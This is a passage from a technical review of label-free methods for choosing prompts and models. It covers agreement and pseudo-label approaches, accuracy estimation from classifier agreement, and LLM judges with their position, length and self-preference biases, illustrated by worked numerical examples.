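The mutual information score evaluates one template at a time, so it can't distinguish a good template from one with every answer swapped. Comparing templates with each other can reveal the difference. If nine templates lead a model to call a review positive and a tenth leads it to call the same review negative, and this happens repeatedly across the dataset, the tenth is probably the bad one. Most methods that compare candidates this way need only the model's answers, so they also work when its probabilities aren't available. They rely on the candidates not sharing too many mistakes.

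### Pooling answers into pseudo-labels

In *Zero-Label Prompt Selection* (Liao, Zheng and Yang, 2022), the model answers every unlabelled item under every template, and a pooling rule combines the answers to each item into one pseudo-label. A template's pseudo-accuracy is the share of items on which its answer matches the pseudo-label, and the method chooses the template with the highest pseudo-accuracy. Yang and colleagues later included this method in their comparison.

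Liao and colleagues try three pooling rules. A majority vote takes the answer that most templates give. The probability mean averages each answer's probability over the templates and takes the highest, and the log-probability mean averages the logarithms instead. The rules can disagree because, under the log-probability mean, one template that gives an answer almost no probability can outweigh several that mildly favour it. Suppose four templates give "positive" a probability of 0.7 and a fifth gives it 0.001. The majority vote and the probability mean (0.56) both return "positive". But the average natural logarithm is −1.67 for "positive" and −0.96 for "negative", so the log-probability mean returns "negative".

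Before pooling, a filter removes templates that produce low-confidence predictions. It scores each template by adding up, across all items, the difference in probability between the two most probable answers. The k-means clustering algorithm then splits the templates into two groups by score, and the filter keeps only the higher-scoring group.

The main test used T0, a model with 11 billion parameters trained on many prompted tasks, and 11 tasks of types absent from its training. The average template reached 60.74% accuracy and the selected one 63.54%. The selected template beat the average on every task, by between 0.05 points (on Winogrande, which asks what a pronoun refers to) and 10.24 points (on CB, which asks whether a text supports a statement). The log-probability mean did best, but the other two pooling rules came within a point of it. Skipping the filter also lowered accuracy by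 less than a point on average. On two smaller versions of T0, selection gained 1.6 and 1.8 points on average, but the selected template did worse than the average one on four of the 11 tasks with one version and on five with the other.

On RTE, another task about whether one text follows from another, the method picked the most accurate of nine templates, but by a narrow margin. That template had a pseudo-accuracy of 94.95% and a test-set accuracy of 86.28%. Two others had pseudo-accuracies of 94.58%, but their test-set accuracy was only 82.31%. A small labelled set was less useful here because five templates tied for first place on it, including both the best of the nine and the worst, which scored 73.29% on the test set. Every pseudo-accuracy was 8 to 13 points above the true accuracy, so pseudo-accuracy was useful for ranking the templates but not for estimating their true accuracy.

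### A wrong majority

An invented example shows how the method can fail. A model classifies ten film reviews using each of five templates. Six reviews are plain, and four are negative reviews written as sarcastic praise. The model recognises the sarcasm under templates A and B but takes the praise literally under C, D and E. It also misclassifies one plain review under each of B, D and E, a different one each time.

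| Template | Plain reviews right | Sarcastic reviews right | Accuracy | Match with majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 of 6 | 4 of 4 | 100% | 60% |
| B | 5 of 6 | 4 of 4 | 90% | 50% |
| C | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 60% | 100% |
| D | 5 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 50% | 90% |
| E | 5 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 50% | 90% |

The majority is right on all the plain reviews and wrong, by three votes to two, on all the sarcastic ones. Template C therefore has perfect pseudo-accuracy and is selected, although it is right on only 60% of the reviews. Template A, which makes no mistakes, ranks fourth. The mean accuracy of the five templates is 70%, so choosing one at random would have been better on average.

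Using probabilities might prevent this. If A and B give "negative" 0.95 on the sarcastic reviews while C, D and E give "positive" only 0.6, the mean probability of "negative" is 0.62. The pseudo-labels are then all correct, and the method selects A. But if the model is as confident under C, D and E as it is under A and B, all three pooling rules fail. The filter might remove the three bad templates, or it might remove A and B if the sarcasm makes the model less certain under those two.

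To test selection when many candidates are bad, Liao and colleagues replaced some of the original templates with poor ones from an automatic search. With half replaced, selection still gained about four points over the average template (58.98% against 54.90%). The gain fell to half a point when 80% were replaced. Bad templates harm the vote less when they lead to different mistakes, because the wrong answers then partly cancel out.

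### Correcting self-consistency

Agreement can also rank templates on maths problems with open answers, where the mutual information score may give every template the same value. One simple method is to sample several answers per question and choose the template with the highest average self-consistency. But this also favours templates that make the model repeat the same wrong answer. In *GLaPE*, Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2024) try to correct for this by comparing templates that lead to the same answer.

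For a given question, let cᵢ be the self-consistency of template i and aᵢ its most common answer. The scores fᵢ are the numbers that minimise

α Σᵢ (fᵢ − cᵢ)² + (1 − α) Σ (fᵢ − fⱼ)²

where the second sum runs over pairs of templates with the same answer. The first part keeps each score close to the template's self-consistency, and the second pulls together the scores of templates that agree. With α = 0.5, the value that Zhang and colleagues use, the solution for a group of k templates with the same answer and mean self-consistency m is

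fᵢ = (cᵢ + k m) / (1 + k)

In the paper's example, two templates lead to the correct answer, 31, with self-consistencies of 100% and 70%. Three others lead to 36, with 70%, 40% and 30%. The formula gives scores of 90 and 80 for the first group and 52.5, 45 and 42.5 for the second. (The paper's own figures differ slightly, apparently because its calculation counts each pair twice.) Before the correction, a wrong template ties with a right one at 70. Afterwards they are 27.5 points apart, because the other two templates that lead to 36 are much less consistent.

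The correction doesn't change the score of a template whose answer no other template gives, because in that case k = 1 and m = cᵢ in the formula. If four templates lead to 31 with a self-consistency of 60% each, and a fifth leads to 36 on every sample, the fifth scores 100 and the others stay at 60. A majority vote would have favoured 31, but GLaPE's scores depend only on how consistently templates produce an answer, not on how many templates support it.

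Agreement can therefore replace labels only if wrong answers are less consistent than right ones. With GPT-3.5, the gap was large on grade-school maths, where average self-consistency was 82.1% for correct answers and 49.3% for incorrect ones. It was much smaller on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require general knowledge, where the figures were 95.4% and 90.6%. The rank correlation between the templates' scores and their accuracy followed a similar pattern.

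| Dataset | Self-consistency alone | GLaPE |
|---|---|---|
| MultiArith (arithmetic) | 0.29 | 0.88 |
| MATH (harder problems) | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Grade-school maths | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| StrategyQA | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| AQuA (algebra) | −0.13 | 0.04 |

The correction raised the correlation on all eight datasets tested, but the correlations in the last two rows are still close to zero. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to questions for which nearly every template produces wrong answers with high self-consistency. For example, GPT-3.5 consistently answered no when asked whether Iggy Pop was named after his father, although its explanation included the fact that the two had the same name. Removing such questions raised the correlation, but finding them requires labels.

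The researchers also used the score to search for new templates. In OPRO, an existing method, a model proposes templates, sees how earlier ones scored and proposes more. The researchers replaced accuracy with the GLaPE score and ran 16 rounds of eight templates. On all eight datasets, the final template's accuracy was within about two points of that of the template found with labels. On AQuA it was two points better, even though the score was almost unrelated to accuracy there. This suggests that good final templates are weak evidence for the score, since a search can end well because most of the proposed templates are decent. The experiment also relied on labels in a small way, because the researchers chose α by comparing accuracies on grade-school maths.

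### Choosing worked examples

The same idea can select the worked examples in a prompt. Wan, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Self-Adaptive Prompting*, have a model answer 64 unlabelled questions without any examples, keep a few of the answers that seem most reliable, and put those questions and answers in front of each new question. The measure of reliability depends on the task:

- For classification, it is low entropy of the answer distribution.
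- For short answers, it is agreement among six samples.
- For long texts such as summaries, it is the average overlap in wording between six samples.

Another term penalizes examples that resemble each other. For long texts, the method also discards outputs with unusually high overlap, because models sometimes continued the input text very confidently instead of doing the task.

On 15 classification tasks, PaLM-540B averaged 68.21% accuracy without examples, 73.80% with the selected examples and 73.28% with five human-labelled examples. Randomly picked examples with the model's own answers gave 72.47%, so most of the gain came from having examples at all, and selecting them by confidence added 1.3 points. On harder reasoning tasks, PaLM 2 scored 54.18% with the selected examples, 52.01% with random ones and 60.39% with human-labelled ones.

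### Recovering accuracies from agreement

Besides ranking candidates, agreement can be used, under strong assumptions, to estimate how accurate each one is. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, posed this problem for patient records, where any observer may have made mistakes and the true answer isn't available.

The simplest case has three classifiers, F, G and H, that answer yes or no. Half of the correct answers are yes, each classifier is equally accurate on both kinds of item, and their errors are independent. Two classifiers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so F and G agree at the rate

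a = p_F p_G + (1 − p_F)(1 − p_G)

where p_F and p_G are their accuracies. Let s = 2p − 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect classifier. The equation then becomes

2a − 1 = s_F s_G

With two classifiers, there is one equation and two unknowns. If they agree on 74% of items, s_F s_G = 0.48, which fits accuracies of 0.9 and 0.8, the same two values the other way round, or 0.98 and 0.75. A third classifier adds one unknown and two equations, which is enough to solve for all three:

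s_F² = (s_F s_G)(s_F s_H) / (s_G s_H)

If the accuracies of F, G and H are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the agreement rates are 0.74 for F and G, 0.66 for F and H, and 0.62 for G and H. Someone who sees only these rates can compute the products 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Then s_F² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so s_F = 0.8 and p_F = 0.9. The same steps give accuracies of 0.8 for G and 0.7 for H.

The square root could also be −0.8, which would make the accuracies 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Three classifiers with these accuracies and independent errors would agree exactly as often as the original three. Platanios and colleagues exclude this solution by assuming that every classifier errs less than half the time. Jaffe and colleagues assume only that more than half of the classifiers are better than chance.

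The calculation compares F and G by how often each agrees with H. In 100 items, F and G disagree on 26. On average, H agrees with F on 15 of these and with G on 11, because H is right more often than wrong and F is right on most of the 26. A lead of 15 to 11 could easily reverse by chance, so ranking the two reliably takes many more than 100 items.

Dawid and Skene solve the more general problem by iteration. Their procedure starts with a guess at the correct answers, often the majority vote, and computes each observer's error rates as if that guess were right. It then guesses again, giving more weight to observers with lower error rates, and repeats both steps until the results settle. Zero-Label Prompt Selection with a majority vote essentially stops after computing the first error rates. In the three-classifier case, the weights are proportional to ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is a classifier's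 accuracy. This gives 2.20 for F, 1.39 for G and 0.85 for H. G and H together have a weight of 2.23, just enough to outvote F.

Each round makes the observed answers at least as probable under the model, but the procedure can settle on a solution that is worse than the best one. Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, avoid the iteration by using covariances, which measure how two classifiers' answers vary together. With yes coded as 1 and no as −1, and independent errors, the covariance of classifiers i and j is

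qᵢⱼ = (1 − b²)(2πᵢ − 1)(2πⱼ − 1)

Here b is the share of items whose correct answer is yes minus the share whose correct answer is no, and π is balanced accuracy, the average of a classifier's accuracy on the two kinds of item. Since the factor 1 − b² is the same for every pair, we can rank the classifiers by balanced accuracy without knowing b, but we need b to estimate the accuracies themselves. If 90% of the correct answers are yes, then b = 0.8, and someone who assumed an even split would estimate 0.74 for a classifier with a balanced accuracy of 0.9. Jaffe and colleagues solve this by estimating b from the way three classifiers vary together.

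In simulations with 100 independent classifiers and 600 items, Parisi and colleagues' method ranked the best classifier first at least 80% of the time and in the top five more than 99% of the time. Many of the classifiers were worse than guessing. But the classifiers were independent by design, and prompt templates for a single model are unlikely to be.

### When candidates share errors

Suppose that G and H now share some of their mistakes and nothing about F changes. G and H keep their accuracies of 0.8 and 0.7, but they are both wrong on 11% of items instead of 6%, which raises their agreement to 0.72.

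| | Independent errors | G and H share errors |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement of F and G | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Agreement of F and H | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Agreement of G and H | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Estimated accuracy of F (true value 0.9) | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Estimated accuracy of G (true value 0.8) | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Estimated accuracy of H (true value 0.7) | 0.70 | 0.77 |

G ranks above F, even though F is still the best of the three. The estimates for F and G are already equal when G and H are both wrong on 8% of items, so a smaller overlap would have been enough to put G ahead.

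Majority voting fails in the same way when the candidates share errors. With independent errors, F matches the majority on 89% of items, G on 85% and H on 77%, which is the correct order. With the shared errors, the figures are 84%, 90% and 82%, so pseudo-accuracy also selects G. The majority itself is right on 90.2% of items with independent errors but only 86.2% with shared errors, which is lower than F's own accuracy.

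The agreement rates don't reveal the problem, because three classifiers with independent errors and accuracies of about 0.80, 0.91 and 0.77 would produce the same rates. Platanios and colleagues propose handling dependent errors by treating the rate at which each group of classifiers errs together as a separate unknown, which gives seven unknowns and four equations for three classifiers. Of the many solutions, they choose the one in which the errors are closest to independent. This may be a sensible default, but here it would choose the wrong accuracy estimates, because those estimates fit the agreement rates with fully independent errors.

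With four or more candidates, we can partly check for independence. If a fourth classifier, I, joins the three, independence requires the covariance of F and G times that of H and I to equal the covariance of F and H times that of G and I. Parisi and colleagues found that a related condition, covering all pairs at once, held well on some of their 17 real datasets and poorly on others. On a few datasets, many of the 33 classifiers made identical errors.

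Candidates can pass such a check without agreeing on the correct answers. Parisi and colleagues also analyse a "cartel", a group of classifiers whose predictions follow some other set of answers. If every candidate belongs to the cartel and departs from its answers independently, the covariances have the same form as before, but the recovered accuracies measure how well each candidate matches the cartel's answers.

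Several templates for one model could behave like this, with each tending to give the model's usual answers. Suppose the usual answer is right on 75% of items, and two templates reproduce it 95% and 90% of the time, whether or not it is right. The method would estimate their accuracies as 95% and 90%, while the true values are 72.5% and 70%. The estimates are far too high, but they rank the templates correctly. If the usual answer were right on only 40% of items, the true accuracies would be 41% and 42%, and the ranking would be wrong.

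Correcting some of the model's usual mistakes lowers a template's agreement score, even when the usual answer is mostly right. If the usual answer is wrong on 25 of every 100 items and a template corrects 15 of those mistakes without changing anything else, the template is right 90% of the time but matches the usual answer only 85% of the time. Ranking by agreement would put it below both of the other templates. Agreement is therefore better for rejecting templates that make the model perform badly than for finding one that improves on most of the others.

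### Free-text answers and a model for each question

Two summaries of an article can both be good without sharing a sentence, so counting identical answers doesn't work for free text. *SMOOTHIE* (Guha, Chen and colleagues, 2024) measures the distances between answers instead. The method uses an embedding model to turn each question and answer into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings are usually close together. It assumes that the true answer has an unknown position (a latent variable) and that each model's answer lies some random distance from it. If the models' errors are independent and average out to zero, the expected squared distance between two models' answers is the sum of their expected squared distances from the true answer.

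Three models again provide enough equations. If δ is the average squared distance between two models' answers, the expected squared distance of model J from the truth is

(δ_JK + δ_JL − δ_KL) / 2

Suppose models J, K and L have squared distances of 1, 2 and 4 from the truth. The squared distances between them are then 3 for J and K, 5 for J and L, and 6 for K and L. The formula gives J a value of (3 + 5 − 6) / 2 = 1, which is correct. If K and L share errors that reduce the squared distance between them to 3, the formula gives 2.5 for J, 0.5 for K and 2.5 for L. K now appears to be the best model, just as G did among the classifiers. With more than three models, Smoothie computes a quality score from each trio and averages the scores.

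Guha and colleagues tested this on seven tasks, including summarisation and answering questions about a passage, with one group of four small models and another of five larger ones. The highest-scoring model was actually the best in nine of the 14 combinations of task and group, compared with about three for random choice. The average rank correlation between scores and true quality was 0.72. In a broader test of 350 such combinations, Smoothie found the best model about 60% of the time and one of the best two 83% of the time. It did badly on factual recall with the small models, where its choice scored 32.1%, compared with 32.7% for random choice and 38.7% for choosing with 50 labelled questions.

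Smoothie can also choose a different model for each question by computing the distances only on similar questions. It worked best when it used only the most similar one. On a mixture of three tasks, choosing a model for each question was more accurate than using the best single model according to the labels. The small models reached 58.7% this way, compared with 52.3% for the best single model and 51.3% for the one that Smoothie chose for the whole mixture. The larger models reached 75.0%, compared with 73.2% and 66.5%. The standard form of the method needs every model's answer to every question. A version that takes less computation learns the scores from 250 questions that all the models have already answered, then runs only the chosen model on new ones. When it chose one model per task, this version did as well as the standard form in 12 of the 14 combinations.

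The results for templates were weaker. Guha and colleagues wrote three to five templates for each of the seven tasks, and Smoothie found the best one on two tasks with Falcon-1B and on three with Llama-2-7B. Random choice would find it on about two. But the selected template beat the average one on six of the seven tasks with each model, sometimes by a wide margin. On factual recall with Llama-2, it scored 68.7%, compared with an average of 45.9%. Smoothie avoided bad templates more reliably than it found the best one, possibly because one model's answers under several wordings are more likely to share errors than answers from different models. Guha and colleagues list the assumption of independent errors among the method's limitations, along with its dependence on embeddings, which may capture only some aspects of meaning. For example, two answers that differ only in a date can have very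 similar embeddings even when one is wrong.

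## Letting a language model compare the outputs

A model judge reads two outputs and picks one as better, so it can compare essays and summaries as well as multiple-choice answers. This method relies on the judge's choices reflecting the quality that the user cares about.

### Self-Supervised Prompt Optimization

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Supervised Prompt Optimization* (SPO), use a judge to improve a prompt step by step. The search starts with a simple prompt that asks for step-by-step thinking, and with three questions from the dataset, without their answers. Each round has three steps:

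1. A model reads the best prompt so far, its outputs and the task requirements, and writes a new prompt.
2. The model that does the task answers the three questions with the new prompt.
3. A judge compares the new outputs with those of the current best prompt, four times and in random order. If the new prompt wins, it becomes the current best.

Each round takes eight model calls, and the search stops after ten rounds. In the main test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the prompts, and GPT-4o-mini answered the questions and judged the answers. The five benchmarks covered graduate-level science, hard maths, fact-checking, navigation puzzles and working out what a pronoun refers to.

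| Method | Uses labels | Average score | Cost per dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompt (the starting point) | No | 63.8 | none |
| Step-back prompt (best handwritten one) | No | 65.0 | none |
| TextGrad | Yes | 63.9 | $13.14 |
| PromptAgent | Yes | 65.0 | $2.71 |
| OPRO | Yes | 66.6 | $4.51 |
| SPO | No | 66.9 | $0.15 |

SPO's lead of 0.3 points over OPRO is too small to mean much on test sets of 150 to 461 questions. SPO averaged 66.3 when GPT-4o wrote the prompts. But it did about as well as the best method that uses labels, at a small fraction of the cost. Much of the saving comes from using so few questions. OPRO, for example, scores each candidate prompt on the whole training set.

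Three questions give little information about accuracy. On the navigation puzzles, the starting prompt was right 89.7% of the time, so it would get all three questions right in about 72% of samples. The judge then has no error to find and can only compare the explanations. Comparing explanations may still help if clearer working leads to fewer mistakes on other questions. In one published run on these puzzles, five of the ten new prompts won, and the later winners told the model to track its position after every move. Using more than three questions eventually stopped helping or lowered accuracy. Xiang and colleagues attribute this partly to the longer text the judge has to read.

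SPO's optimised prompts also improved the outputs of all three models tested on writing, role-play and humanities questions, and smaller models that used them often beat larger ones. However, GPT-4o judged these comparisons, and GPT-4o-mini had judged outputs during the prompt search. The two models may well have similar preferences, so the result is weak evidence that people would prefer the new outputs.

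Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that random ordering does not remove all of the judge's biases. They argue that the remaining biases do not affect the overall trend, because each verdict serves only as a reference for the next round. That argument is hard to accept, since the verdict decides which prompt is kept. Wu, Verma and colleagues (2025) later reported less favourable results for SPO in *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer*, where they tested it with Llama-3.3-70B on 16 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of reasoning puzzles. On about half the tasks, SPO's prompt did worse than no added instructions, mostly by small margins.

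### Prompt duels

SPO discards the losing prompt after one comparison on three questions, so a few bad verdicts can eliminate a good prompt. Wu and colleagues' Prompt Duel Optimizer (PDO) instead keeps a record of wins and losses for a pool of prompts. It treats the choice of prompt as a dueling bandit problem. In an ordinary bandit problem, someone repeatedly picks one of several options and learns from the payoffs. In the dueling version, each trial compares two options and reveals only which one won. For each PDO duel, two prompts receive the same input and the judge picks the better output.

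One prompt beats another if it wins more than half of their duels. A prompt that beats all the others is a Condorcet winner, but there may not be one, because A can beat B while B beats C and C beats A. PDO therefore returns the prompt with the highest Copeland score, which is the number of other prompts it beats. A pool of 50 prompts has 1,225 pairs, too many to compare thoroughly, so PDO uses Double Thompson Sampling to choose which pair to test next.

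Suppose there are three prompts and 25 duels per round, and nine rounds are over. For a pair of prompts compared in N duels, the method puts a margin of √(α ln t / N) on either side of the observed win rate, where t is the current round number and α is 1.2.

| Pair | Duels | First prompt's win rate | Range with margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 100 | 0.54 | 0.37 to 0.71 |
| A against C | 50 | 0.76 | 0.52 to 1.00 |
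| B against C | 75 | 0.60 | 0.41 to 0.79 |

Round 10 then goes as follows:

1. The method counts how many opponents each prompt might still beat. A and B might each beat both of the others. C's win rate against A is at most 0.48, so C might beat only B, and it drops out as the first pick.
2. For A and B, the method draws a random win rate against each opponent from a Beta distribution, which is wide when there have been few duels. Suppose A draws 0.48 against B and 0.77 against C, while B draws 0.51 against A and 0.58 against C. B is above one half twice and A only once, so B is the first pick, although A has the better record.
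3. B's results against A and C are both still uncertain, so either could be its opponent. The method draws again, this time for each opponent's chance of beating B. If A draws 0.55 and C draws 0.38, A is the second pick.
4. A and B meet in 25 duels. If A wins 14 of them, its record against B becomes 68 wins in 125.

The random draws are called Thompson sampling, and "double" refers to the separate draws for the two picks. The draws direct most duels to strong prompts but sometimes select prompts whose quality is still uncertain.

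PDO also adds new prompts through mutation. At rounds 10 and 20 of 30, a model rewrites the three leading prompts to produce ten new ones, which replace the ten prompts with the lowest Copeland scores. Mutation raised accuracy significantly on eight of the 16 BBH tasks.

Llama-3.3-70B wrote the prompts and judged the duels in the main tests. When two prompts gave different answers to a BBH question, the judge had to pick the correct answer; when the answers matched, it compared the reasoning. PDO had the highest accuracy of the label-free methods on 13 of the 16 tasks. On Web of Lies, a task about working out who is telling the truth, it reached 94.2%, compared with 86.1% for the best alternative. But on two of the three tasks where PDO did not come first, its chosen prompt did worse than no added instructions.

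MS-MARCO contains real search queries with human-written answers. On four types of question, a model scored the final outputs from 1 to 5 by comparing them with those answers. After 15 rounds, prompts chosen by Double Thompson Sampling scored 0.04 to 0.13 points higher than prompts chosen with randomly selected duels. Pairwise comparison also worked better than having the judge score each output separately in seven of eight combinations of model and question type.

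### Judge noise and circularity

Much of the variation between tasks arises because the judge is more reliable on some tasks than on others. Wu and colleagues measured how often the judge picked the correct answer when two prompts led to different answers.

| Task | Llama-3.3-70B as judge | Claude 4.5 Sonnet as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric | 59% | 87% |
| Tracking-7 | 89% | 98% |
| Web of Lies | 85% | 99% |

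The Geometric task is to identify the shape that a set of drawing commands produces, and the Tracking-7 task is to keep track of seven objects as people swap them. In a test with 20 prompts, the method found the best prompt by round 4 with a perfect judge. With Llama as the judge, the method's leading prompt rose to second place on Tracking-7 but stayed between sixth and eighth on Geometric. Using labels to choose prompts from the pools in the main test raised accuracy on Geometric from 59.8% to 71.2%.

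A stronger judge greatly reduces these errors, but it might also be able to answer the questions itself. Wu and colleagues suggest paying for a strong judge during the search and then running the chosen prompt on a cheaper model. They also found that verdicts on reasoning were noisier than verdicts on answers. Counting each reasoning verdict as 0.7 of a win for the preferred prompt and 0.3 for the other often made the search more stable.

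On MS-MARCO, Llama both guided the search and scored the results, so PDO might have found prompts that raised Llama's scores without improving the answers. To check, Wu and colleagues had four other models rescore outputs from ten PDO prompts and ten SPO prompts on one type of question. PDO scored higher than SPO under all four, by 0.09 to 0.20 points, compared with 0.18 under Llama. In a separate check on 20 examples where Llama had scored the two outputs differently, an average of 87% of ten human raters agreed with Llama about which output was better. These results make it unlikely that a bias unique to Llama explains PDO's lead, but 20 examples are few, and the rescoring would not reveal a bias that all five models share.

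### Ranking whole models

Someone who wants to rank models may not know which one to trust as the judge. *Ranking Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (Dhurandhar, Nair and colleagues, 2024) takes three models at a time and uses each to judge the other two. Each model's vote goes to whichever of the other two gives answers closer to its own, so no model has to read or grade anything. If two models vote for each other, the third is ranked worst.

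Suppose models I, J and K are right on shares a_I, a_J and a_K of the items, and no two models ever give the same wrong answer. I and J must both be right on at least a_I + a_J − 1 of the items. K can agree with either of them on at most a_K, so K is certain to come last if

a_K < a_I + a_J − 1

If models I and J are right on 90% and 80% of the items, the method ranks K last whenever K is right on less than 70%. If two models can give the same wrong answer on up to a fraction m of the items, the condition becomes a_K < a_I + a_J − 1 − m. With m = 0.1, K's accuracy must be below 60%. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the paper's example, the accuracies are 80%, 60% and 40%, which just misses the condition, but the method still identifies the worst model.

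A greedy version ranks a larger set of models by repeatedly dropping the worst of three and adding another. Even when the condition holds for every trio, its order for the top two is random. A full version runs every trio and gives more weight to models that do well, much as Dawid and Skene's procedure gives more weight to accurate observers.

On news summaries from 40 models, the full version's rankings had an overlap of 0.89 with the true ranking, where 1 means identical. Ranking models by how well they matched the most common word pairs gave 0.81. In a smaller test with ten models, the two versions scored 0.84 and Prometheus-2, a model built for judging, scored 0.81, a difference within the variation between trials. The true rankings came from comparisons with reference summaries, not human ratings.

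The method did very badly in simulations with few possible answers, because a weak model that wrongly answers "no" votes for another model that answers "no". But the best simulated model in that test was right only 50% of the time, which is no better than guessing on a yes-or-no question. The result is therefore weaker evidence against using the method with models that are usually right.

When outside judges are available, they may differ in reliability. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, estimate judge reliability and model quality together from the same comparisons. They extend the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, a standard way to turn pairwise results into scores. The probability that judge k prefers model i to model j is

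P = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ_k (s_i − s_j)))

where s is a model's quality score and γ_k measures how sharply judge k separates good models from bad ones. If two models' scores differ by 1, a judge with γ = 2 picks the better one 88% of the time, and a judge with γ = 0.1 does so 52% of the time. The fitting procedure chooses the scores and the γ values that make the observed verdicts most probable, so near-random judges have little influence.

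In simulations where judges differed in reliability, weighting them equally gave biased scores. Adding more comparisons made this worse, because the confidence intervals narrowed around the wrong values. On Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbots, weighting judges by reliability gave a ranking of 20 models that had a rank correlation of 0.996 with the human ranking, compared with 0.970 for equal weights. The weighting moved GPT-4 from third to first, although GPT-4 led Claude-v1 by only 0.003 and their confidence intervals almost coincided.

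Xu and colleagues stress that γ measures how well a judge separates models along the estimated ranking, not whether its verdicts are correct. If most judges favour long answers, a judge that does so consistently can receive a high γ, while one that ignores length looks noisy. The statistical model also assumes that judges err independently, but a panel of similar language models may contain far fewer independent votes than members.

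### What a judge's preference measures

A verdict depends on the judge model, its instructions and the material it is given. Missing material can matter more than the judge's ability. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), judges looked for errors in texts based on a source. On one benchmark, the best judge without the source had a balanced accuracy of 0.587 (0.5 is guessing), while the worst judge with it reached 0.775. A judge comparing summaries from different prompts should therefore see the original article.

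The judge may also lack the expertise that some tasks require. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) reports that a model's grades for written legal work differed substantially from those of human examiners.

Length can influence a verdict too. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four judges compare summaries of 200 science articles from the Guardian. The longer summary won 74% of the decided comparisons. When every summary had to be about a tenth of its article's length, the figure fell to 57%. Some of the original advantage may have been deserved, since a longer summary can include more facts. But in a prompt search without a length limit, a prompt could win just by making the outputs longer.

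### Position bias

Swapping the order of two outputs can change a judge's verdict, and checking for this requires no labels. If the verdict changes, it was wrong in at least one order. Zarei and colleagues found that swapping summaries of equal length changed the winner in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the layout. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested 1,120 answer pairs and found inconsistent verdicts in 25% of them for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and 76% for Llama3-8B.

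Some judges strongly favour one position. In *BayesJudge* (2026), 908 of Claude Haiku 4.5's comparisons depended on the order of the texts. It chose the second text both times in 794 of them and the first text both times in one. The favoured position can also depend on the prompt's layout. With the article above the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 picked whichever summary came first in both orders for 52% of Zarei and colleagues' pairs, and whichever came second for 1%. With the article below the summaries, the figures were 7% and 26%. The summary next to the article had the advantage in seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout.

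Randomising the order prevents this bias from consistently favouring one prompt, but the bias still adds noise. Suppose an unbiased judge would prefer prompt A's output to prompt B's in 70% of duels, and the actual judge picks the second text regardless of quality in 40% of them. If A always comes first, it wins only 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% of duels and loses overall. In random order, it wins 0.42 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 62%. This lead is smaller than it would be with an unbiased judge, so detecting it takes almost three times as many duels. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that position bias is strongest when two responses are close in quality, as outputs from the best few prompts often are.

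Zarei and colleagues let judges call a tie when comparing two summaries. On its own, this made verdicts less consistent in six of eight settings, because many judges called a tie when the summaries were shown in one order and picked a winner in the other. When judges then compared the summaries on four separate criteria, allowing ties and requiring a written analysis before the verdict reduced inconsistency by 44% to 65%, compared with doing neither. But the same summary won in both orders in only 9% to 29% of comparisons, and most of the others were ties. More consistent verdicts may therefore provide less information for choosing a prompt. The study did not test whether these verdicts agreed better with people's.

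Other remedies are to train the judge to give the same verdict in both orders, or to include the effect of order in the ranking model, as *DIAL* (2026) describes. A judge can pass all these checks and still be wrong, because it can consistently prefer the worse output.

### Self-preference

Self-preference is a judge model's tendency to favour its own outputs. It matters most when comparing models. If all the candidate prompts run on the same model, the bias should affect every output similarly and largely cancel out.

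Early studies may have exaggerated how much judges favour their own answers. A judge that cannot solve a question may vote for its own wrong answer simply because it cannot recognise the right one. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Across 37,448 comparisons, the judges mostly voted for wrong answers just as often when another model had written them. Only 10.4% of the measured self-preference remained after subtracting the rate of votes for the other model's wrong answers.

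The remaining self-preference varied between models. On the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average vote of 62%, 19 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. For Llama-3.1-8B, the difference was 0.3 points. Asking judges to reason before voting reduced self-preference in some cases and increased it in others, including for Qwen models.

The evidence is mixed on whether hiding which model wrote each output prevents self-preference. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a task designed to remove differences in style and quality. Self-preference disappeared when the judges did not know the source. When labels were added, the judges raised their scores for selections marked as their own and lowered them for those marked as another's, whether or not the labels were true.

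In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answers higher than outside judges did, even when names were hidden. Showing the names slightly reduced the effect, and removing the scoring rubric did not weaken it. Judges may be responding to text that resembles their own writing, which hiding names does not change. They also favoured other models from their own family about as much as themselves, so using a judge from a different family is a better safeguard than hiding names. However, apparent favouritism can also reflect real differences in quality, according to related work reviewed in *Who Judges Matters* (2026).

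### When the judge cannot solve the task

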